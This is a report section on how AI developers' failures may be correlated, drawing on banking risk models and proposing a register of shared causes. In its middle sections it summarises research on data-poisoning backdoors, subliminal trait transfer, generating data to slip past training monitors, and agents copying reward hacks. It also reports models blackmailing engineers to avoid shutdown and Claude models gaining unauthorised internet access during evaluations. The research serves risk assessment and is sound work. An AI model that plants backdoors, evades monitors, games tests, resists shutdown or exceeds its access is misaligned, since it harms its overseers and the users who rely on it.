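In an earlier example, a model's yearly risk was about 1% if the industry's test method worked and about 10% if it did not, with even odds of each. The best estimate is 5.5%, and both figures are 4.5 points from it, so the industry-wide variance is 4.5², or about 20. Suppose the developer's own circumstances add a typical uncertainty of 0.5 points if the method works and 4 points if it fails. The model-specific variance is then the average of 0.5² and 4², or about 8. The shared doubt about the method therefore accounts for 71% of the total variance.

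If a regulator averages the risk over five such developers whose own circumstances are unrelated, the model-specific variance falls to a fifth, about 1.6, and the shared part rises to 93% of the total. The industry-wide share of the uncertainty therefore depends on whether the assessment covers one developer or the average, even for the same five models. The regulator would gain most from research into the test method, while a single company can also reduce its uncertainty noticeably by investigating its own circumstances.

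The result depends on what the assessor includes in *M*. If the five developers also share a supplier of training data that the assessor left out, the uncertainty about that supplier is counted in the model-specific part. The calculation then divides it by five as though it would cancel out, and the regulator's estimate looks more certain than it is. An assessor can check for this by describing *M* in words and asking whether the developers' errors would still be related if its true state were known. If they would, the description is incomplete.

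### Vasicek's model for rare failures

Variance is a poor guide to rare events that either happen or don't. Banks have this problem with loans, since most borrowers repay and a bank fails only if unusually many default together. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, set out a model that he had first worked out in technical notes of 1987 and 1991. In it, a company defaults if the value of its assets falls below what it owes. After some rescaling, each company has a hidden score

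Xᵢ = √ρ·M + √(1 − ρ)·Zᵢ

where *M* is a common factor such as the state of the economy and *Zᵢ* is the company's own luck. *M* and all the *Zᵢ* are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The square roots ensure that each score also has a variance of 1 and that any two scores have correlation ρ.

A company defaults if its score falls below a threshold, which Vasicek chooses so that the average chance of default is *p*. The function Φ(x) gives the probability that a standard normal quantity is below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so the threshold is Φ⁻¹(*p*). For a *p* of 1% this is about −2.33. Once *M* is known, only the company's own luck is uncertain, and solving for *Zᵢ* gives the chance of default in that state:

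p(M) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·M) / √(1 − ρ) )

For AI, the score could represent a developer's margin of safety, and a low value of *M* could mean that tests or safeguards used throughout the industry work badly. The result *p(M)* is a *conditional risk*, a risk stated under an explicit assumption about a common factor.

With *p* at 1% and ρ at 0.2, the conditional risk is 0.47% when *M* is at its average of 0. It rises to 5.5% when *M* is −2, and *M* falls below that level about 2% of the time. At the worst one-in-a-thousand level of *M*, the risk is nearly 15%. The average over all states is still 1%, so a developer could correctly report "1%" without disclosing that most of the risk comes from a few bad states.

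In this model, ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores. The correlation between the failures themselves is much lower, about 0.02 in the example just given. An assessor who measured how often models fail together and used that figure as ρ would greatly underestimate the shared risk.

Banking rules use a version of Vasicek's model. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the formula, which requires enough capital to cover losses in 999 years out of 1,000. For loans to large companies, the formula uses a ρ between 0.12 and 0.24, based on supervisors' default records. The Committee explains that it chose a one-factor model so that banks could calculate the capital for each loan without considering the rest of the portfolio, and that it did not mean to favour this kind of model over others. The rules therefore show that the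 model is practical, but they are weak evidence that one factor is enough.

The shared part matters most for extreme outcomes. Vasicek calculates that a lender with a large loan portfolio, a *p* of 1% and a ρ of 0.4 needs capital equal to 11 standard deviations of the portfolio's loss to keep its own chance of default at or below 0.1%. If losses followed a bell curve, 3.1 standard deviations would be enough.

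### Ten developers and a hidden flaw

Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that none occurs is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the chance of at least one is 9.6%. The chance of three or more is 0.011%, or about one year in 9,000.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten share a hidden flaw, perhaps a training method that produces models that behave well only during testing. If the flaw exists, each developer has a 15% chance of failure. If not, each has a 0.26% chance. Each developer's average risk is still about 1% (0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 0.26%).

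The chance of at least one failure is now

0.05 × (1 − 0.85¹⁰) + 0.95 × (1 − 0.9974¹⁰) ≈ 4.0% + 2.5% = 6.5%

and the chance of three or more is 0.9%, about 80 times the figure for independent failures. The table also shows Vasicek's model with ρ at 0.47, which produces the same correlation between failures as the hidden flaw does.

| Failures in one year | Independent | Hidden flaw | Vasicek's model |
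|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 9.6% | 6.5% | 6.9% |
| At least two | 0.43% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| At least three | 0.011% | 0.90% | 0.69% |
| At least five | 0.000002% | 0.05% | 0.12% |

The expected number of failures is 0.1 a year in all three columns. Correlation makes years without any failure more common and raises the average number of failures in the years that have any.

The correlation between any two developers' failures is only 0.10 in both the hidden-flaw and Vasicek columns, but that is enough to raise the chance of three failures by a factor of 60 to 80. Five or more failures are about two and a half times as likely in Vasicek's model as in the hidden-flaw model, although the average risk and the correlation are the same. An assessor who reports only those two numbers has therefore not established how likely the worst outcomes are.

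Here too, the effective number is misleading, because it is suited to averaging estimates rather than counting catastrophes. A correlation of 0.10 makes ten developers equivalent to about five independent ones by this measure. Five independent developers would have a 4.9% chance of at least one failure and a 0.001% chance of three or more. Both figures are too low for the ten correlated developers, the second by a factor of about 900.

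### When one failure is enough

Whether correlation raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe in this example depends on how many failures it takes to cause one. If a single model could escape its developer's control and do irreversible damage, what matters is the chance of at least one failure, which is lower when the models may share a hidden flaw (6.5%) than when they fail independently (9.6%). But if society could contain one or two failures by switching to other developers' models, what matters is the chance of three or more. That chance is 0.9% with the possible shared flaw and 0.011% with independent failures, so the shared flaw accounts for nearly all of the danger.

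Prices in credit markets follow the same pattern. In *Valuation of a CDO and an nth to Default CDS*, Hull and White (2004) calculated the cost of five-year insurance against defaults among ten companies, each with about a 1% chance of defaulting per year. One contract pays out on the first default, another on the second, and so on. The table shows the yearly cost as a percentage of the insured sum, for three values of the correlation between hidden scores.

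| Contract pays on | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First default | 6.03% | 4.40% | 2.93% |
| Second default | 0.98% | 1.39% | 1.37% |
| Third default | 0.12% | 0.53% | 0.79% |
| Fifth default | 0% | 0.08% | 0.31% |

Insurance against the first default becomes cheaper as correlation rises, while insurance against the third becomes more than six times as expensive. An insurer of AI failures would be in a similar position. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites a specialist at the insurance broker Aon, who said that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer but can't easily price the correlated losses when an AI provider that many customers depend on fails.

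The 6.5% figure is only somewhat reassuring, because the comparison holds each developer's risk at 1%. An assessor who had never thought of the hidden flaw would have estimated a risk of 0.26% for each developer and 2.6% for at least one failure. Taking the flaw into account raises the 2.6% to 6.5%. A newly suspected common flaw normally raises the individual risks as well as the correlation, so it increases the overall risk even where a single failure is enough to cause the harm.

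### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

Stock markets produce new returns every trading day, and banks have years of default records, but there is no such record for catastrophes from frontier AI. Even with ordinary failures at the rates in the example, an assessor could go several years without seeing one and learn little about whether the developers' failures are correlated, because the probability of a year without any is 90.4% if the developers are independent and 93.5% if they may share the flaw.

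Nearly all of the 0.9% chance of three or more failures comes from multiplying the 5% chance that the flaw exists by the 18% chance of three or more failures if it does. Both numbers are judgements, and halving the 5% halves the answer. An assessor should therefore publish both, so that a reader who disagrees with one can redo the calculation.

Markowitz thought that even investors should start from statistics and then adjust them by "the judgment of practical men". AI risk assessments have to rely much more on judgement. Substitute data, such as how often models make the same mistakes on ordinary tests, can help, but it can also mislead. Hull and White note that traders often took the correlation between two companies' share returns as the correlation between their defaults. Models of this kind failed badly in the 2008 financial crisis. AI models might make similar arithmetic mistakes and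 still have unrelated catastrophic failures, or the reverse.

The shape of the common factor's distribution is also a guess. When Hull and White replaced the bell curve for *M* with a distribution in which extreme values are more common, the cost of insuring against a fifth default rose from 0.08% to 0.13%, even though the correlation and each company's risk stayed the same. They could check which of several shapes best fitted market prices. An AI assessor has no such prices, so should try more than one shape.

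A second difference is that there are few frontier developers. The Basel Committee's formula leaves out borrowers' own risks because it assumes that a bank has many small loans, so those risks cancel out. Ten developers are too few for that, and in the hidden-flaw example the developers' own luck still accounts for 46% of the variance in the number of failures.

Vasicek gives an approximate correction for small portfolios, which replaces ρ with ρ + δ(1 − ρ), where δ is the sum of the squared loan weights. For ten developers of equal size, δ is 0.1, and the corrected value is the same (1 − ρ)/*n* + ρ as in the variance formula. But developers are unlikely to be equal in size. If one had 55% of all use and nine others had 5% each, δ would be about 0.33, as it would be for three equal developers, so even having many companies might not spread the risk much.

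These formulas are harder to apply to the size of losses. A bank can't lose more than it has lent, and the Basel Committee considers it inefficient to hold capital against losing the entire loan book, because that is so unlikely. Nobody can set a similar limit on the harm from an AI catastrophe, and preparing for an outcome that kills most people can't be dismissed as inefficient. If possible losses have no limit, their variance may not be finite. It is safer to apply the formulas to the number of failures, or to the errors in probability estimates, and to analyse the severity of the harm separately.

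Each failure may do more harm when others occur at the same time. Several at once could overwhelm the people responding to them, and there might be no trustworthy model left to help. If total harm grew with the square of the number of failures, the expected harm in the example would be 0.11 units a year if developers' failures were independent and 0.20 with the hidden flaw, although the expected number of failures is the same in both cases. Lenders face a milder version of this problem. More borrowers default during a recession, and the Basel Committee requires banks to allow for larger losses on each defaulted loan at those times.

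The word "diversification" can also mislead. An investor who buys a second share usually puts less money into the first, but a new AI developer adds to the risk from existing ones unless it takes over some of their dangerous uses. Going from ten independent developers to twenty, each still with a 1% chance of failure, makes the average failure rate more predictable but raises the chance of at least one failure from 9.6% to 18.2%. More variety among developers makes simultaneous failures less likely only if the number of developers and their individual risks stay about the same.

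## Tracing what models inherit from shared data and methods

The ten-developer calculation required a probability for one hidden flaw. Before estimating it, an assessor needs a list of the flaws that several developers could plausibly share. A register of causes shared between AI developers, so far only a proposal, would work much like the risk registers that companies in many industries keep.

### Starting from the assessment's own claims

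For each claim the risk assessment relies on, the assessor asks whether it would probably be false for rivals' models too if it were false for the developer's own, and why.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview using experience with earlier models, monitoring of training data and tests of abilities such as keeping secrets. If the monitoring misses harmful data, someone at Anthropic may have misconfigured the monitor, which is a model-specific fault like the missing filters on contractors' chats. Alternatively, the data may be of a kind that no current monitor detects, in which case rivals with similar monitors would miss it too. Because one claim can fail for either kind of reason, the register should have a row for each reason rather than for each claim.

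A row does not need a probability yet, and requiring one would leave out the causes that people understand least. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a failure mode, the mechanism by which a system can fail, from a risk, which also includes the failure's likelihood and severity. One of the paper's failure modes is "monoculture collapse", in which AI agents built on similar models all fail on the same input. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer based on that work, extends the idea to models from different companies, which makes it similar to "correlation" in the Zurich and St. Gallen study.

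### Overlapping web data

Developers start with pretraining, in which they train a model to predict text, much of it from the public web. If two developers train on the same pages, their models can learn the same things from them, even if the companies have no contact.

Some of the web text that models train on is about AI itself, including stories about rogue machines and research papers about models that scheme. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that training on descriptions of misbehaving AI can make models more likely to misbehave. Every developer that trains on web text has some exposure to this risk, although each filters the text differently.

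An attacker can also plant pages to give a model a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger phrase does. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many it takes. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then gibberish.

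At every model size tested, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

Differences in the size of developers' datasets therefore offer little protection. Suppose an attacker publishes 1,000 poisoned pages, and four developers each keep 30% of them after filtering. Each then trains on about 300 poisoned pages, enough to install the backdoor regardless of how much other text it uses. A fifth developer with a stricter filter keeps 8%, or 80 pages, and probably avoids the backdoor. The attack is a common factor, and each developer's filter determines its sensitivity to that factor,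 like β in Sharpe's equation.

A frontier assessment should not use the figure of 250 as a threshold, because the largest model in the study was small by frontier standards and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened a second backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

A developer can search its own data, but not its rivals', for triggers it knows about. It can't search for triggers that nobody has discovered, and ordinary tests are likely to miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

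### Distillation and subliminal learning

Distillation is a more direct route, because one model's outputs become another's training data. Some of these links are public. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and volunteers have trained open models from five developers on outputs attributed to Claude. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) describes these links and finds that it takes fewer distinct attacks to break a group of models with a common teacher.

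A student model can also pick up traits that are invisible in the data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains more than numbers and train the student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the cat.

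More worrying traits can pass the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher cheat at computer chess, for example by overwriting the board. After training on the teacher's number lists, the student tried to cheat in 58% of games, up from 11%. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student answered in French for 23.5% of these prompts and for none with men's names, so it had partly learned the trigger as well as the behaviour. In both cases the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next number, which contain more information than the numbers alone.

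The teacher and student in these experiments had the same *base model*, the network as it was before the researchers changed it. Cloud and colleagues thought this was essential. When they used GPT-4.1 as the teacher and a Qwen model as the student, a preference for owls did not pass between them. Their explanation was that if two models start from the same parameters, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves its parameters in the same direction as the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. If this explanation were complete, subliminal learning would rarely pass traits between the models of rival frontier developers, which mostly train their own base models.

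Later experiments found some transfer between models without a common base. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students on number lists from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no such preference. The table shows how often a student's preference was stronger than every control's, and the typical size of the increase in those runs.

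| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Other results also indicate that traits transfer much more readily between models with a common base. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports training a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number lists, generated by a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo, another open model.

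Experiments with number lists may understate the danger, though, because a company copying a rival would more likely use ordinary text. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Draganov and colleagues, who passed traits between model families through text. Tang and colleagues also transferred a preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. A company could mainly use that method to distill its own models or openly released ones, since it would rarely have a rival's full probabilities.

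Developers could easily overlook an inherited trait. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student model named the wolf in 50% of answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as its training, but in only 13% without it. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues still found it in one small model after training all of its parameters. For now, an assessor can treat a common base model as a strong link and distillation between separately built models as a weaker one that still belongs in the register.

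### Similar post-training methods

After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and complete tasks, a stage called post-training. Two models can acquire the same fault in this stage even if their developers share nothing with each other. For example, if both developers reward their models for appearing to finish a task, both models may learn to fake success.

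Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Similar post-training could explain this, as could web text about AI or some feature of the dilemmas that makes any model look bad. The assessor should list these as separate causes until an experiment distinguishes them. For example, a developer could retrain a small model without the web text about AI and see whether the behaviour remains.

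Developers can observe how rivals' models behave, but not the training that produced the behaviour. In summer 2026, Anthropic ran simulations on models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek.

Developers also commonly screen training data for harmful content. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned but still pass a monitor similar to Anthropic's own. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it succeeded after enough attempts. Data optimised this way may never arise by accident, and monitoring is only one of Anthropic's defences. Still, if five developers use similar monitors and all report clean data, their reports could be wrong for the same reason.

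### Common contractors, software and hardware

Developers often buy post-training data from outside contractors, and one contractor may serve several developers. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor, a risk less studied than web poisoning. When they trained a Llama model to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

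A developer that tests a contractor's dataset in isolation can miss poisoned data. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model answer in German. A model trained only on the poisoned lists never did, but adding clean lists of the same kind made the backdoor work. Two developers could therefore buy the same dataset and only one end up with a backdoor, depending on what other data each mixed in.

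Contractors also build tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations built by the same partner. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but it could search only its own records. If the partner had supplied similar evaluations to other developers, each would have to search its own records, and only the partner could identify them all.

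Developers also depend on many of the same chips, cloud services and open-source programs. A bug in a widely used training program could put the same error into several models, and a security flaw could expose several to theft. There is less evidence that this route spreads misbehaviour, but one case shows how a link between models can go unnoticed. Researchers use PolyPythia, a collection of open models, to study the effects of starting training from different random parameters. Tang and colleagues discovered that the models released for this purpose had not been given different starting parameters, and trained two replacements. Anyone who had treated the originals as independent would have overestimated how much evidence they provided. The researchers had access to the models' parameters, which outsiders don't have for most frontier models.

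### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models can come to share a fault once they work together, even if their training has nothing in common. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests but allowed them to report a problem and stop.

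Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a file showing their teammates' earlier work. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Catching cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw a cheat in the file still cheated.

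Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

The agents' parameters never changed, so the cheating habit did not last long. When a second problem followed in the same conversation, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had come across an accepted cheat and 32% among the rest. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

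Models also differed in how easily they picked up cheating. An accepted cheat increased cheating in every OpenAI model Vaid tested and in the open models Llama and Qwen, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This difference may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Each of Vaid's networks used a single model, so the experiments did not measure how fast cheating would spread between agents from different developers. A developer that tests its agents one at a time would not see cheating spread, but a company that runs mixed teams could look for it in the teams' shared records.

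### A sample register

The rows below are examples of what a register might contain. A real register would also list the claim in the assessment that each cause could undermine.

| Cause | Route | Developers exposed | Evidence | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web pages | Overlapping web data | Unknown | 250 documents were enough in models of up to 13 billion parameters (Souly and colleagues) | Each developer, in its own data |
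| Hidden trait in a teacher model | Distillation | Known for some open models, unknown for most closed ones | Strong with a common base model, weak without one (Tang and colleagues) | The student's developer; outsiders in part |
| Rewards for apparent success | Similar post-training | Possibly most | Similar misbehaviour across the industry, cause unproven (Kutasov and colleagues) | Each developer, by changing its training |
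| Misconfigured test environment | Common contractor | One known, others unknown | Four incidents with one partner (Anthropic) | The contractor and its clients |
| Bug in a training program | Common software | Unknown | One case in research models (Tang and colleagues) | The program's maintainers and users |
| Copied cheating | Agents' shared records | Depends on who combines agents | Strong in most models tested, absent in one (Vaid) | The company running the agents |

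### Entries that trade secrecy leaves blank

The entries for exposed developers are the hardest to fill in, because companies treat their training data, methods and suppliers as trade secrets. Even paying customers learn little about them. OpenAI, for example, gives no details of how its fine-tuning service trains a model, which is partly why Nief and colleagues studied open models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary can't show whether two companies' training data includes the same 250 documents.

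Outsiders can partly reconstruct which models descend from which. The method in *Stemma* (2026) needs the suspected ancestor's next-word probabilities but only ordinary text answers from the suspected descendant. A developer could therefore check whether a rival's product derives from its own model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes alternatives, including one that needs only ordinary access to both models but can't tell which came first, and another that can tell but needs the models' parameters.

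A negative result from such a test does not rule out a shared cause, and none of these tests would reveal that two companies used the same contractor. *Stemma* counts two models as unrelated if neither descends from the other or from a common ancestor, even if their training was similar. It also assumes that the suspected company does not alter its model's answers to avoid detection.

Independent reviewers may see confidential material, but usually from one company at a time. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions, and METR expects different terms in future. A reviewer trusted by several developers could compare their confidential lists of suppliers and data sources,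 which none of them can do alone, and publish only the number of overlaps.

Until someone does this, an assessor can work out how much a blank entry matters. Suppose a contractor has a 2% chance each year of delivering a corrupted dataset, and each client independently has a 50% chance of missing the problem. A developer that uses the contractor then has a 1% risk, however many other clients there are. If it is the only client, this cause can't make three developers fail together. If all five developers in the industry are clients, the chance that at least three fail is also 1%. The developer can therefore estimate its own risk without the client list, but a regulator needs the list to estimate the chance of several failures. The register should give the number of clients as "unknown, between one and five", since a reader could take an empty cell to mean that no other developer is exposed.

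## Measuring how strongly models fail together

An assessor who can't find out which data and suppliers two developers have in common can still compare how their models behave. If the models often give the same wrong answers to the same questions, their errors may well share a cause, even if nobody can identify it yet. Researchers have compared hundreds of models this way, mostly on exam questions. These comparisons are harder to interpret than they look, and the results may not carry over to failures that could cause a catastrophe.

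### Why raw agreement misleads

How often two models give the same answer mostly reflects how accurate they are, so it is a poor measure of how strongly they fail together. Suppose two models each get 90% of true-or-false questions right and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Two models that each get half the questions right, also with unrelated mistakes, agree on only 50%. The first pair agrees more often only because its models are more accurate.

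Looking only at mistakes doesn't fully solve the problem, because some questions are harder for every model. Suppose no model ever misses the easy half of an exam, and each model misses 40% of the hard half, independently of the others. Each model's overall error rate is 20%. Multiplying 20% by 20% gives an expected rate of 4% for two models both being wrong, but they are both wrong on 8% of the questions. Their errors have a correlation of 0.25 only because the questions differ in difficulty.

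### Corrected measures on a hundred questions

Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and every question has four options. Both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10. On 6 of those 10 they choose the same wrong option. The table compares them with two unrelated models of the same accuracy.

| Measure | These two models | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 76% | 65% |
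| Both wrong | 10% | 4% |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 60% | 33% |
| Correlation of errors | 0.38 | 0 |
| Chance-adjusted agreement (CAPA) | 0.31 | 0 |

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) mainly measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This measure excludes questions that both models get right, so high accuracy alone does not inflate it. But it doesn't show how often the models are wrong together. Two models that were both wrong on only one question in a thousand, and chose the same wrong answer, would score 100%.

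CAPA comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

In the example this is (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.31. An older measure, error consistency, has the same form but counts any two wrong answers as agreement, even if they differ, which gives 0.38 here. CAPA can also use the probability a model assigns to each option. To find the observed agreement on a question, the researchers multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the results. Two models that narrowly prefer different options therefore count as fairly similar.

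For risk assessment, the most relevant row is usually the share of cases in which both models are wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate it from the two error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation ρ between the errors:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example, this is 0.04 + 0.375 × 0.16 = 0.10. A second model can therefore be a poor check on the first because its mistakes are related to the first model's or because it makes many of them.

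Gorbett and colleagues tested whether 15 open models from five families could tell true claims from false ones. With one method of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity, errors correlated at 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. But pairs from different families accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, close to the 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another method, pairs from different families did so slightly more often than pairs from the same family. Differences in accuracy between models mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

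All of these measures need an answer key, which doesn't exist for many questions about catastrophic risk. As a partial substitute, Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both, they share at least one error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this method caught 30% to 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their written answers. It misses cases where both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it can establish a minimum for shared errors but can't show that two models are independent.

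### Errors across several hundred models

Kim and colleagues analyzed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models on HELM were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Nearly every pair of models chose the same wrong answer more often than they would have at random.

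The random level of 33% assumes that models are equally likely to choose any wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so two good models could choose the same one even if their training had nothing in common. The gap between 60% and 33% is therefore an upper estimate of the effect of common causes in training.

On the Hugging Face questions, pairs of models from the same company agreed on errors 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs with the same base architecture did so 7.6 points more often. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, since agreement rose by about 5.5 points for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy.

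In one unusual HELM pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of all the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. This overlap would justify adding an entry to the register of shared causes and asking both companies about it, though it doesn't prove that one model derives from the other.

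The researchers also simulated a job market, using 20 models' ratings of 60 CVs for 30 jobs. If 20 firms each interviewed a quarter of the applicants and chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random from the 20, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for any of the jobs, but the simulation still illustrates how little protection many separate decisions can provide.

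Goel and colleagues studied whether more capable models are more alike. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA was clearly higher among the more accurate models. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger in post-trained models, which fits the idea that similar methods make models more alike but doesn't establish it.

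Similarity also affects how models grade one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others. After controlling for accuracy, every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own.

### Whether hard questions explain the correlation

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards. Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. They used a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability, then uses these to predict how likely the model is to answer correctly. They then measured the correlation that these predictions didn't explain. Most of the apparent excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

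This is not conclusive, because the method has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models hardly seemed correlated. The correlation appeared once they added other companies' models, which got some of the "hard" questions right. They also proved that a flexible enough account of the questions can explain away any pattern of joint failure. How much of the correlation counts as excess therefore depends partly on the analyst's choices.

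The dispute over whether to adjust for difficulty matters less for estimating risk than for reducing it. If five models all miss a warning sign, the harm is the same whether the sign was subtle or the models inherited the fault from shared data. An assessor who wants to predict joint failures should therefore not adjust for difficulty. Adjusting for it helps with choosing a remedy, because more varied training data may do little for a problem that is hard for any model.

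### The corrected study of 67 models

A faulty answer key can also make models look as if they fail together. In June 2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* reported that 67 models from 21 providers had all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions. That is 5.2%, about two and a half times the rate predicted by a one-factor model similar to Vasicek's, fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models. The result seemed to show an industry-wide weakness.

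In September the study's website, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), corrected the figure to zero. An audit had traced 16 of the 17 failures to grading faults, such as a reference answer of "x=5" that no response could match. The other came from an answer that was cut off too early. The study also first reported that all models failed 10 of 79 questions on the free-response version of a science exam, but most of those 10 made no sense without their multiple-choice options. Each of the 54 well-posed questions was answered correctly by at least one model.

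The original headline result is therefore unsound, and the corrected one is mildly reassuring. But zero failures in 330 questions is compatible with a true rate of about 1%, which would be high for a catastrophe. A question also counts as a failure only if all 67 models miss it, so one that the five leading models all missed would not count if any of the other 62 happened to get it right.

The study's mathematical argument survives the correction. It proves in general what the hidden-flaw example illustrated, that correlations between pairs can't determine how often a whole group fails. Take three models, A, B and C, and an exam with four questions:

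| Question | Wrong in the first case | Wrong in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | None |

In both cases, each model misses half the questions and any two models fail together on a quarter of them, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second. An assessor worried about several developers failing at once should therefore count the questions that several models miss together, and read each one to check that the failures are real.

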